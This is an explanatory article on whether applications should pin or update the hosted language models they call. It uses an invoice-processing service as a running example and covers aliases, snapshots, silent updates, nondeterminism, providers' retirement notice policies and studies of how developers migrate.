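# Pinning versus updating AI models that other software depends on

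## What an application depends on when it calls a hosted model

Many programs now use a large language model for some of their work, and most of their developers do not run the model themselves. Instead, the programs send text through a network interface (an API) to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model and sends text back. A model used this way is called a hosted model. The provider can change, restrict or withdraw it, and developers have to deal with the effects on their programs.

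A builder has two broad options, pinning and updating. Pinning means calling one fixed version of the model until the builder decides to change it. Updating means moving to newer versions as they appear, either by hand or by letting the provider make the switch. A pinned version eventually becomes unavailable, and until then it may lack safety fixes that newer versions have. A new version may break something that worked.

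A service might read 10,000 supplier invoices a day. It sends the text of each invoice to a hosted model and asks for a fixed set of fields (supplier, invoice number, date, currency, tax and total) in JSON, a text format of named values that other programs can read. An accounting program uses the fields to schedule the payment, and nobody checks most of the results. If the model gets one invoice in a thousand wrong, the service makes ten wrong payments a day. If the model starts writing dates in another format, all 10,000 invoices may fail.

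### Names for models and for changes

Every request includes a model identifier, which specifies the model that should answer. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the builder changing any code.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot that the company promises not to change. Specialists confuse the two as well. In *Silent Updates*, a survey of what nine model providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one passage and treat it as a fixed snapshot in another.

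DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the alias `deepseek-chat` in service since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. An invoice service that called it throughout that period would have run on a series of different models without any change to its own code.

Behaviour drift is a change over time in what an application gets back for the same requests. One cause is an alias that moves. Another is a silent update, a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date. Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update includes an undisclosed change to a safety filter, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

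### One request, layer by layer

An application that uses a hosted model to turn an invoice into JSON depends on several components. A pinned model identifier normally fixes only two of them, the model's weights and its tokenizer. The developer can separately fix the API version and the wording of the instructions, and the provider controls the rest.

The API version governs the form of requests and replies. Anthropic has callers name a version in each request, and it promises in *API versions* to keep that version's existing inputs and outputs, though it may add new ones. A new version can remove some of them. The version dated 21 October 2026 removed `temperature`, which controls randomness, and two related settings, so any request that uses this version and still sends them fails on every model. Suppose the invoice service sets temperature to 0. It keeps working with Claude Sonnet 4.6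 on the older API version but breaks if the builder moves to the new one. It also breaks if the builder keeps the older version and moves to Claude Opus 4.7 or later, because those models reject any non-default value, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

Providers also reserve the right to make some changes that they regard as harmless. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists a change in the order of properties in a JSON response as backwards-compatible. This applies to the wrapper that OpenAI puts around the model's text, not to the invoice fields inside that text, but a program that reads the wrapper's properties by position would fail if their order changed.

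The application also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with the invoice. A builder who calls the API directly writes most of these instructions and can keep them under version control, but one who uses the provider's finished products or toolkits also inherits instructions and default settings from the provider. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the company's coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes outside the models themselves. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works before it answers) from high to medium, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line, but a broader set of tests later included one that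 showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The API was unaffected, but the changes did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so an invoice service built on it could have got worse while its model identifier stayed the same.

Safety filters can stop a request before the model's answer arrives. Several recent Claude models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, have classifiers that screen requests and can decline them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the caller then receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* notes that this response carries HTTP 200, the code for success. An invoice for laboratory reagents might conceivably set off a biology filter, and a service that checks only for error codes would then pass the accounting program a reply with no usable fields.

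The filter may vary by account. OpenAI applies extra checks to some requests about cybersecurity and biology, based partly on the account's recent activity. The filter may also vary by host. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default, while OpenAI's own API, serving the same model, does not. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey tied its content policy to a particular model version, so a builder should assume that filters can change even when the snapshot does not.

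A router then chooses the machines that will process the request. No provider in the survey reveals that choice in its responses. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect changes in hosted models, notes that successive requests probably reach different graphics processors (GPUs). It also suggests that a provider might switch to a lighter model at busy hours, but does not show that any provider does this.

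The tokenizer splits the invoice into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a total such as 1,249.50 becomes several tokens. The model then uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to turn those tokens into a score for every possible next token. Weights only work with the tokenizer vocabulary they were trained on, so a snapshot normally includes both. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a given identifier. Callers have to take such promises on trust, because the model name in a response is the provider's own assertion, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the system answering is the one the provider evaluated.

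Finally, an application depends on the serving stack, which is the software, hardware and numerical precision the provider uses to run the model. Lower precision saves memory but can change the model's answers. Together AI, a hosting company, says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq, another host, doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. A provider can also change its stack without changing the model's identifier. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change, and considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause when a model starts behaving differently under the same identifier.

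For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other existing models carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. The models' identifiers did not change. Anthropic named the models and gave a date, so the update was not silent, but a builder who had pinned Sonnet 4.6 and did not read the notes would not have known about it.

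### Why the same request can get different answers

Even if every layer stood still, the service could send one invoice twice and get two different replies. Part of this is deliberate. For each position in the reply the model gives every token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an invoice shows both an issue date and a delivery date, and the token that begins the issue date scores 2 points higher than the only other likely token. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the issue date about 88% of the time, and at 0.5, about 98%. If all 10,000 invoices had this ambiguity, a temperature of 0.5 would still produce some 180 wrong dates a day. As the temperature falls towards 0, the chance of picking the highest-scoring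 token approaches 100%, so builders who want repeatable output set the temperature to 0 where the API still allows that.

In practice, a temperature of 0 does not make a hosted model repeatable, because of how computers do arithmetic. They store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token.

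*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes changes in the order of the additions to batch size. It argues that the common explanation, that a GPU's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong. He and the lab ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its routines divide up the sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same invoice can get very slightly different scores at noon and at three in the morning. This usually makes no difference, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards then builds on a different token.

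The lab measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after an improvement.

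People who run a model on their own machines can make this trade themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, built on the lab's work, for the open-source serving program SGLang. Callers of a hosted model can use a repeatable mode only if the provider offers one.

The figure of 80 answers does not carry over to invoices, because an essay of 1,000 tokens has far more places to diverge than a dozen short fields. A total printed clearly on the page probably scores far higher than any alternative. The fields at risk are those with two plausible readings. Scores do vary on commercial services, though. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the returned probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

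A single changed answer doesn't prove that a service has drifted, since the service might have given the new answer yesterday too. Chauvin and colleagues treat two services as equivalent only if they give the same distribution of responses to every prompt, so evidence of drift has to come from repeated requests.

### How a hosted model differs from a software library

Programs have long depended on other people's code, usually in libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. A developer can download one version of a library, record it in a lockfile (a list of the exact versions in use) and keep running that copy for years after its author stops maintaining it. Developers normally can't download a hosted model. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) attribute the difficulty of depending on such a model to providers updating models silently and withdrawing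 them on a schedule, neither of which the developer controls.

Their experiments, on models that are now old, show the effect of the first of these. When OpenAI's alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` moved from its March 2023 snapshot to its June 2023 one, accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A developer using the alias could have lost or gained accuracy without changing anything, depending on how they had written their prompt.

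Providers withdraw a model in two steps. They first deprecate it, which means they announce that it will be withdrawn but continue to serve it. They later retire it, which some providers call shutdown, and requests to it fail from that date. Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, giving users two months' notice. The retirement covered both the dated snapshot and the alias, so an invoice service that still called either one in December would get an error for every invoice. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them again some day, but for now customers cannot call them.

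Pinning therefore postpones a change of model and gives the builder some say over when it happens. For the invoice service the choice looks like this:

| | What the builder gets | What the builder pays or risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Pinning** | Weights that stay the same, so that prompts and tests tuned to them remain relevant; a change of model at a time the builder picks, up to retirement | A forced move when the provider retires the snapshot; no benefit from safety fixes or better accuracy in newer weights; filters and serving stack that can still change |
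| **Updating** | Newer abilities and safety fixes; usually more time before the next retirement | Fields that used to come out right and now do not; fresh testing for each version; with an alias, a switch on a day the provider picks |

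## Choosing between an alias, a fixed snapshot and weights you hold

A builder can call an alias and let the provider choose the version, call a snapshot that stays fixed until its retirement, or download a model's weights and run them without the provider. Downloading works only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. For hosted models, a single, easily misread string in a configuration file often determines whether the software uses an alias or a snapshot.

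### Aliases

A provider that offers an alias promises little more than that some current model of a certain kind will answer. The more the name covers, the more can change at once. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a narrow case. On 13 January 2026 the company moved `gpt-realtime-mini`, the alias of a small voice model, from the snapshot of 6 October 2025 to that of 15 December. Developers had already been able to call the new snapshot by its full name for four weeks. The old one also stayed available under its full name, so a developer who saw a problem could switch back by editing one line.

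A broad alias can move from one generation of models to the next. `gemini-flash-latest` refers to the newest release in Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models, and Google allows that release to be a preview or experimental version. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reprints Google's changelog, Google moved the alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, the same day it made that model generally available. Google promises two weeks' notice by email, but only before breaking changes. As recently as July 2026, it described the notice without that limit. Google might not count a new date format as a breaking change, even though it would break the invoice service's accounting program.

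OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for whatever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI announced six versions of it between 5 May and 24 November 2026, and each time recommended other models for production.

Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under the alias `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek kept that name, and the name `deepseek-coder`, so that existing programs would go on working. `deepseek-coder` had referred to a separate coding model, but when DeepSeek released V2.5, which combined general and coding abilities, it pointed both names to the new model. Programs that had chosen different models for different jobs now had the same one. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so the updates were not silent, but the invoice service would not have failed in a way that prompted its builder to read them.

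An alias doesn't necessarily outlast the model behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who used `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production asked whether plain `gpt-5-mini` would remain available after the dated snapshot was shut down. OpenAI will shut down both on 11 December 2026. Even an alias with "latest" in its name can be retired, as OpenAI has set a shutdown date of 1 December for `chatgpt-image-latest`.

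On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the model's name doesn't settle the matter at all. The builder sets up a deployment of a model, the program calls that deployment, and an upgrade policy determines whether the version moves. For its Standard deployments Microsoft has offered three policies:

| Azure policy | Before the version retires | When it retires |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-update to default | Moves when Microsoft adopts a new default version | Has normally moved already |
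| Upgrade when expired | Stays fixed | Moves to a newer version |
| No Auto Upgrade | Stays fixed | Stops working |

Microsoft has since reworded these options, and lets customers change the policy later in the deployment's settings. A colleague with access to those settings could therefore unpin the invoice service without touching its code. The builder also has to check the policy for each deployment at the start, because the default may not be the same for every model. When Shah (2026) asked about an unexpected upgrade on Microsoft's question forum, a company moderator described automatic updating as the default, but Microsoft notes that automatic updates cover only some models.

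### Fixed snapshots

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise about snapshots, and it releases any updated version under a new identifier. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has used dateless names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` for snapshots, and it calls the belief that these names always lead to the newest version "a common misconception". This settles whether a dateless name refers to a fixed snapshot, a question on which Abraham and Bucknall's paper contradicts itself.

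OpenAI describes a snapshot as a way to lock in a version so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. It used to put dates in snapshot names, but the names for several recent models have none. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for its most capable model at release, lists only `gpt-6-astra`. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists `gpt-5.6-luna` as the default snapshot, but Microsoft's *gpt-5.6-luna* gives the model's version as 2026-07-09, the day OpenAI released it.

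Google recommends that production applications call a specific stable model, but promises only that such models "usually don't change". On its cloud platform, a single name can serve as both an alias and a stable version. None of the names below includes a date, and a builder would need the providers' documentation to sort them correctly.

| Identifier | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | An alias for the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, until Anthropic retired both |
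| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | A fixed snapshot |
| `gpt-5.6` | An alias that leads to `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `gpt-5.6-luna` | A snapshot, by OpenAI's description |
| `gemini-2.0-flash` on Google Cloud, May 2026 | An alias for `gemini-2.0-flash-001` |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` on Google Cloud, May 2026 | Both an alias and the stable version behind it, according to Google |

Even when a model's name is fixed, the provider can still repair the software around the model. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them. The bug had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. It had made a smaller repair of the same kind to GPT-5.4 in March. Neither repair changed the model identifiers. An invoice service that sends plain text would have been unaffected,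 but one that sends scans might have started reading them better overnight, making its earlier test results out of date.

### How much providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, compares these practices across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One person answered 29 questions about each provider, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers independently. The results most relevant to pinning are these:

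| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in identifiers | 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 |
| Document a snapshot that builders can pin | 5 |
| Document changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 |
| Publish a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Name the evaluated snapshot in a safety report | 1 |
| Let an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

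The gap between nine and five matters most to a builder choosing which model name to use. A version number in an identifier helps people tell releases apart, but it doesn't commit the provider to keeping that release unchanged. For changes in behaviour, Abraham and Bucknall give the count as four in a sentence but three in the score beside it, an error that a second independent rater might have caught.

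The zero in the last row is better supported, because the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and technical appendices for a counterexample to every question on which all nine providers scored zero. In their GPT-5 example, OpenAI's safety report gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while its API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't identify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest, having stated that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but customers still can't check that this snapshot is the one answering their requests.

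Independent testing could fill part of the gap, but providers' terms can limit it. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking, and five other providers restrict using their services for competing products, in language that could also cover benchmarking. A builder testing a model for their own application is in a different position from a rival publishing a comparison, but it is still worth reading the terms before publishing any results.

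The scorecard measures disclosure, so a provider's score isn't evidence of how often or how carefully it changes its models. OpenAI had the highest total, 23 points out of 37, yet it moved several aliases on a single day in January.

### The same model from different hosts

Many models are available from more than one company, so a builder who pins a version also has to choose who runs it. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* said that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. But a builder who switches hosts has to change the identifier, because `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` becomes `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, and names on Amazon's Bedrock service carry the prefix `anthropic.`.

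Identical weights also don't guarantee identical answers, because hosts differ in their content filters and numerical precision. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model. A builder who finds a cheaper host for an open-weight model might therefore be unable to tell whether it runs the model at lower precision.

Different platforms can retire the same model months apart. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A model can also last longer on its developer's API than on a cloud platform. Chalaba (2026), in *Azure Open AI model update*, reported that Azure would retire the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini on 1 October 2026, whereas OpenAI plans to keep that snapshot running until 14 January 2027. A single cloud platform may have two schedules.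 On Google Cloud, Anthropic sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it manages, and Google sets them for those Google manages.

A host may also redirect requests for an old model name instead of letting them fail. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Groq's release notes on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, describe automatically migrating requests from older identifiers to newer variants. This keeps a program running, but its builder no longer gets an error that would have revealed the model change.

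### Weights you hold

One hosting company, Replicate, offers a stricter kind of pinning. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. A builder can record the hash and keep calling exactly that version, much as a lockfile fixes a version of a library. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample. The builder still relies on Replicate to load the files matching the hash and keep them available.

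A builder who downloads the weights no longer relies on a provider to keep the model available. The builder can compute the hash, store several copies and run the model for as long as suitable hardware exists. A hosted model can still be retired after a customer customizes it. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, on the same schedule as the models they are based on.

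To keep the model's behaviour the same, the builder has to save the weights, the tokenizer, the template that arranges instructions and invoice text into the model's input, and the generation settings. A new release of the inference software, which loads the weights and computes the answers, can still change the rounding, as can a different type of GPU. That can change the answer for a field where two values are nearly tied. Repeatable answers also require software whose results don't depend on batch size, which brings the slowdown that the Thinking Machines Lab measured.

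Precision deserves its own line in the builder's records because the builder will constantly be tempted to lower it. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 60 at four bits, which fits on far less hardware. If the builder lowers the precision to save money, they are in effect processing invoices with a new model, and the old test results no longer apply.

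A builder who holds the weights also has to maintain the system that runs them. The inference software will need security patches, and each patch may alter the answers, so the builder again has to choose between staying on a known version and updating. Here the builder controls the date and can keep the old version for comparison. The builder also has to replace failed machines, provide enough capacity for the busiest hour and have somebody available when the service stops.

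Running weights you hold may also cost more than using an API if the workload is modest. If each invoice uses 2,000 input tokens, including the instructions, and 150 output tokens, ten thousand invoices a day use 20 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens. At OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-5.6 Luna ($0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens), this costs $5.80 a day. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, renting it around the clock costs $48 a day, excluding wages, but a builder who could process all the invoices in an hour or two each night would pay much less. With GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI lists at $10 and $50, the same tokens would cost $275 a day. Any reasoning before the answer would add to the cost of either model.

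Holding the weights also limits the choice of model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the weights of Claude, Gemini or GPT-6, so a builder who needs the strongest models can't pin them this way. A weaker model can probably copy a dozen fields from an invoice, but only a test on real invoices can confirm that.

### How often developers leave the version open

A "code smell" is a pattern in code that isn't necessarily a bug but tends to cause trouble later. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) describe nine such patterns in programs that call language models, including failing to pin the model version. They compiled the list from academic papers, official documentation, engineering blogs and existing code, then built a tool that finds the patterns by reading source code without running it.

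The tool examined 171,194 files from 692 open-source projects and found at least one of the nine patterns in 73.5% of the projects. The researchers also checked a sample of 381 files by hand. About 91% of the tool's warnings in that sample were correct, but it found only 72% of the real cases. Because the 73.5% covers all nine patterns, including leaving the temperature unset, the tool flagged at most that share of projects for unpinned models.

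Model names also make any count of this kind less reliable. A tool that looked only for a date would wrongly report `claude-sonnet-4-6` as unpinned, and a tool that reads only source code can't detect an upgrade policy in Azure's settings. Open-source projects also include many demonstrations and experiments, for which an alias is a reasonable choice, so the share of pinned models could be quite different among production services, such as those that pay invoices.

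### The choice for the invoice service

The invoice service should call a fixed snapshot. Nobody checks most of its results, so if the provider changed the model through an alias, wrong payments could go out before anyone noticed. Holding the weights would give the builder more control than the job seems to need, and a small hosted model is likely to be cheaper at this volume. Holding them would be the better choice if a contract or an auditor required the company to reprocess old invoices with the same model years later, because no hosted snapshot is guaranteed to be available that long.

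The builder should look up the chosen identifier in the provider's documentation, since its form doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version, and keep it in one setting that every part of the program reads. On Azure, "No Auto Upgrade" suits this service better than "Upgrade when expired". If the builder misses the retirement date, the service stops and invoices are left unprocessed until it is fixed, whereas an automatic upgrade would let an untested model schedule payments. For an assistant that answers casual questions, a builder might reasonably choose "Upgrade when expired".

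An alias is still useful for tests that don't affect payments. The builder could send a few hundred old invoices to it every week and compare its answers with the known correct fields. If a newer version confuses issue dates with delivery dates, the builder will find out while the pinned snapshot is still processing the live invoices.

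## Planning for the date a pinned model is retired

The invoice service now calls a fixed snapshot. On the day the provider retires that snapshot, every request will fail and the accounting program will stop receiving invoices. The builder needs a tested replacement running before then, so the first step in planning is to find out how much notice the provider gives.

### How much notice providers give

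OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most of its models. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives customers 14 days under its *Model Support Policy*. Amazon has two notice periods for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and each model's reference page states which one applies, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Databricks, a data-analysis company that hosts models, also has two notice periods.

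| Provider | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days | A "not sooner than" date for most active models |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once a successor is out | No new users in the last month |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | Retirement date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; 30 days for previews |
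| AWS (Bedrock) | 6 months for most new models, 45 days for the rest | No new customers during the notice period |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Access only for recent users |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Can follow the developer's own schedule for models from companies such as OpenAI |

OpenAI seems to have broken its six-month rule. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is 92 days' notice. Thirteen days earlier it had given 182 days' notice for GPT-5.1. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement. The company might be treating these models as specialised variants, but its examples of those are chat, coding and deep-research versions, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 is one of these. A builder who depends on an OpenAI model should plan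 for only three months' notice.

The policy can also change while a builder relies on it. In August 2026, the three-month notice class in OpenAI's *Deprecations* covered only specialised variants. By November, OpenAI had added image models to it, and on 10 November it gave the image model `gpt-image-2` 92 days' notice. In June, it had given three older image models 182 days.

A model removed from ChatGPT may still be available in the API. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged, and developers could keep calling the model for another eleven months.

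Anthropic's customers can expect little more than the minimum notice. The company announced five dated retirements in 2026, each with 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas Claude 3 Opus had 189 days in 2025. The most recent announcement, on 23 November, set Claude Opus 4.5's retirement for 22 January 2027. The "not sooner than" dates give customers more time to prepare, since Anthropic usually sets them a year after release, but a model can stay active past its date. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its date on 15 October 2026 and was still active at the start of December.

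Google offers its models through two services with separate retirement schedules. One of them, the Gemini API, is for individual developers, small teams and companies. Google gave API users 103 days' notice of Gemini 2.0 Flash's retirement, but 15 days' notice for three video models and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

A pinned name on the Gemini API can also keep working after its model is withdrawn. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price due to last until 31 December. On 8 October, 56 days after the release, it deprecated the model and began routing its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose requests now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash. These redirects, like Groq's, would have kept a program running, but on a model its builder might never have tested. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform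 release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash as supported for its cloud customers on 16 November.

Azure is the most predictable of the large services. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, so builders can know it long before the 60-day email arrives. Microsoft does not extend these dates, but it can bring one forward because of a security or compliance problem. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the grounds that a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one when customers have to move. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October, exactly 18 months after the date in its identifier and three months before OpenAI's shutdown date for the model. GPT-4o mini also had an earlier retirement date on Azure than at OpenAI.

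On Bedrock, a model's retirement date can depend on the region. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets a minimum of 12 months on the service and six months' notice. Claude 3 Haiku got six months' notice in most regions, from 10 March to 10 September. But for Mumbai, Singapore and Seoul, AWS lists a notice period of 34 days, from 10 October to 13 November. AWS also warns that customers may lose access to a deprecated model after 15 days without using it, so a program that calls a model once a month could fail well before the published date.

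### How long models have lasted

The dates published by OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough idea of how long a pin can last. These are the lifetimes of ten snapshots, counted from the date in the identifier to the retirement date:

| Snapshot | Date in identifier | Retirement | Lifetime in days | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027, planned | 891 | 92 |
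| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 774 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027, planned | 640 | 92 |
| o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 23 Oct 2026 | 555 | 184 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026, planned | 491 | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027, planned | 447 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 61 |
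| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 Mar 2026 | 1 Apr 2027, planned | 380 | 182 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 61 |

The date in a model's identifier isn't always its release date. According to endoflife.date, a community-run site that tracks when products lose support, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 23 days after the date in its name. Customers will therefore have had it for 424 days. The gap was eight days for Claude Sonnet 4 and six for Claude 3 Haiku.

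The shorter lives of the newer models in the table may not be typical, because the table includes only models whose providers have set a retirement date. Long-lived models from late 2025 are therefore still missing. GPT-4o, which had the longest life of the ten, would have been missing until October 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 has been available for more than 400 days and has no retirement date.

The time that matters to a builder runs from the day they adopt a model to the day it is retired. A team that moved to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 June 2026 had 182 days to use it. AWS Transform, an Amazon tool that helps customers change models, does not recommend any model within 90 days of its end of life (AWS, 2026). That minimum is short for a service that needs two months or more to test and adopt a replacement. If two models do equally well on the invoices, the builder should normally pin the newer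 one.

### How developers have handled retirements

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what open-source projects did when a model they used was retired. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 2024 to September 2026. The search combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "model_not_found", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these commits to a retirement announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those involved models that had already shut down.

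Two graduate researchers then read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Many of the others updated a list of models or just mentioned a model's name. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after, so Kim reweighted the results to correct for them. The correction raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

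The typical change came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late changes, only 9% came within a week of shutdown and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience didn't seem to help much either. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late the first time and the same share were late afterwards, although the fixes for later retirements came sooner.

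Kim's main explanation is the length of the notice. An estimated 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only 13% were late (14% in the paper's table of individual retirements). Kim fitted a model in which the odds of a late migration fall as the notice period *N* grows:

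odds of being late ∝ N^(−1.36)

Under this formula, doubling the notice divides the odds that a developer is late by about 2.6. If 89% of developers were late with 60 days' notice, about 76% would be late with 120.

The one-year case has a large influence on this result, and it differs from the others. The Assistants API was a whole interface for building assistants, so leaving it meant rewriting code, and developers may have planned ahead because the job was bigger. For five other OpenAI retirements, which had 179 to 234 days' notice, Kim reports that between 59% and 97% of migrations were still late. Pooled by number of commits, about 78% were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic's models on the same uncorrected basis. The OpenAI retirements had roughly three times as much notice as Anthropic's but only a fairly small improvement, so it is doubtful that longer notice alone would get most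 developers to move on time.

Google's retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash doesn't settle the question either. Kim treats it as a natural experiment, because Google postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and finds that weekly migrations barely changed. But Kim dates the postponement to early March, while Google's changelog lists the 1 June date in an entry for 18 February. Some of the weeks Kim counts as before the postponement may therefore have come after developers knew about it.

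The 82% appears to include many applications that didn't break. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a production system, while 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure and 14% tidied up lists of models. Combined with the 82%, this suggests that about a third of all migrations were repairs after a shutdown. The true share could be higher, since developers don't always describe the problem in a commit message.

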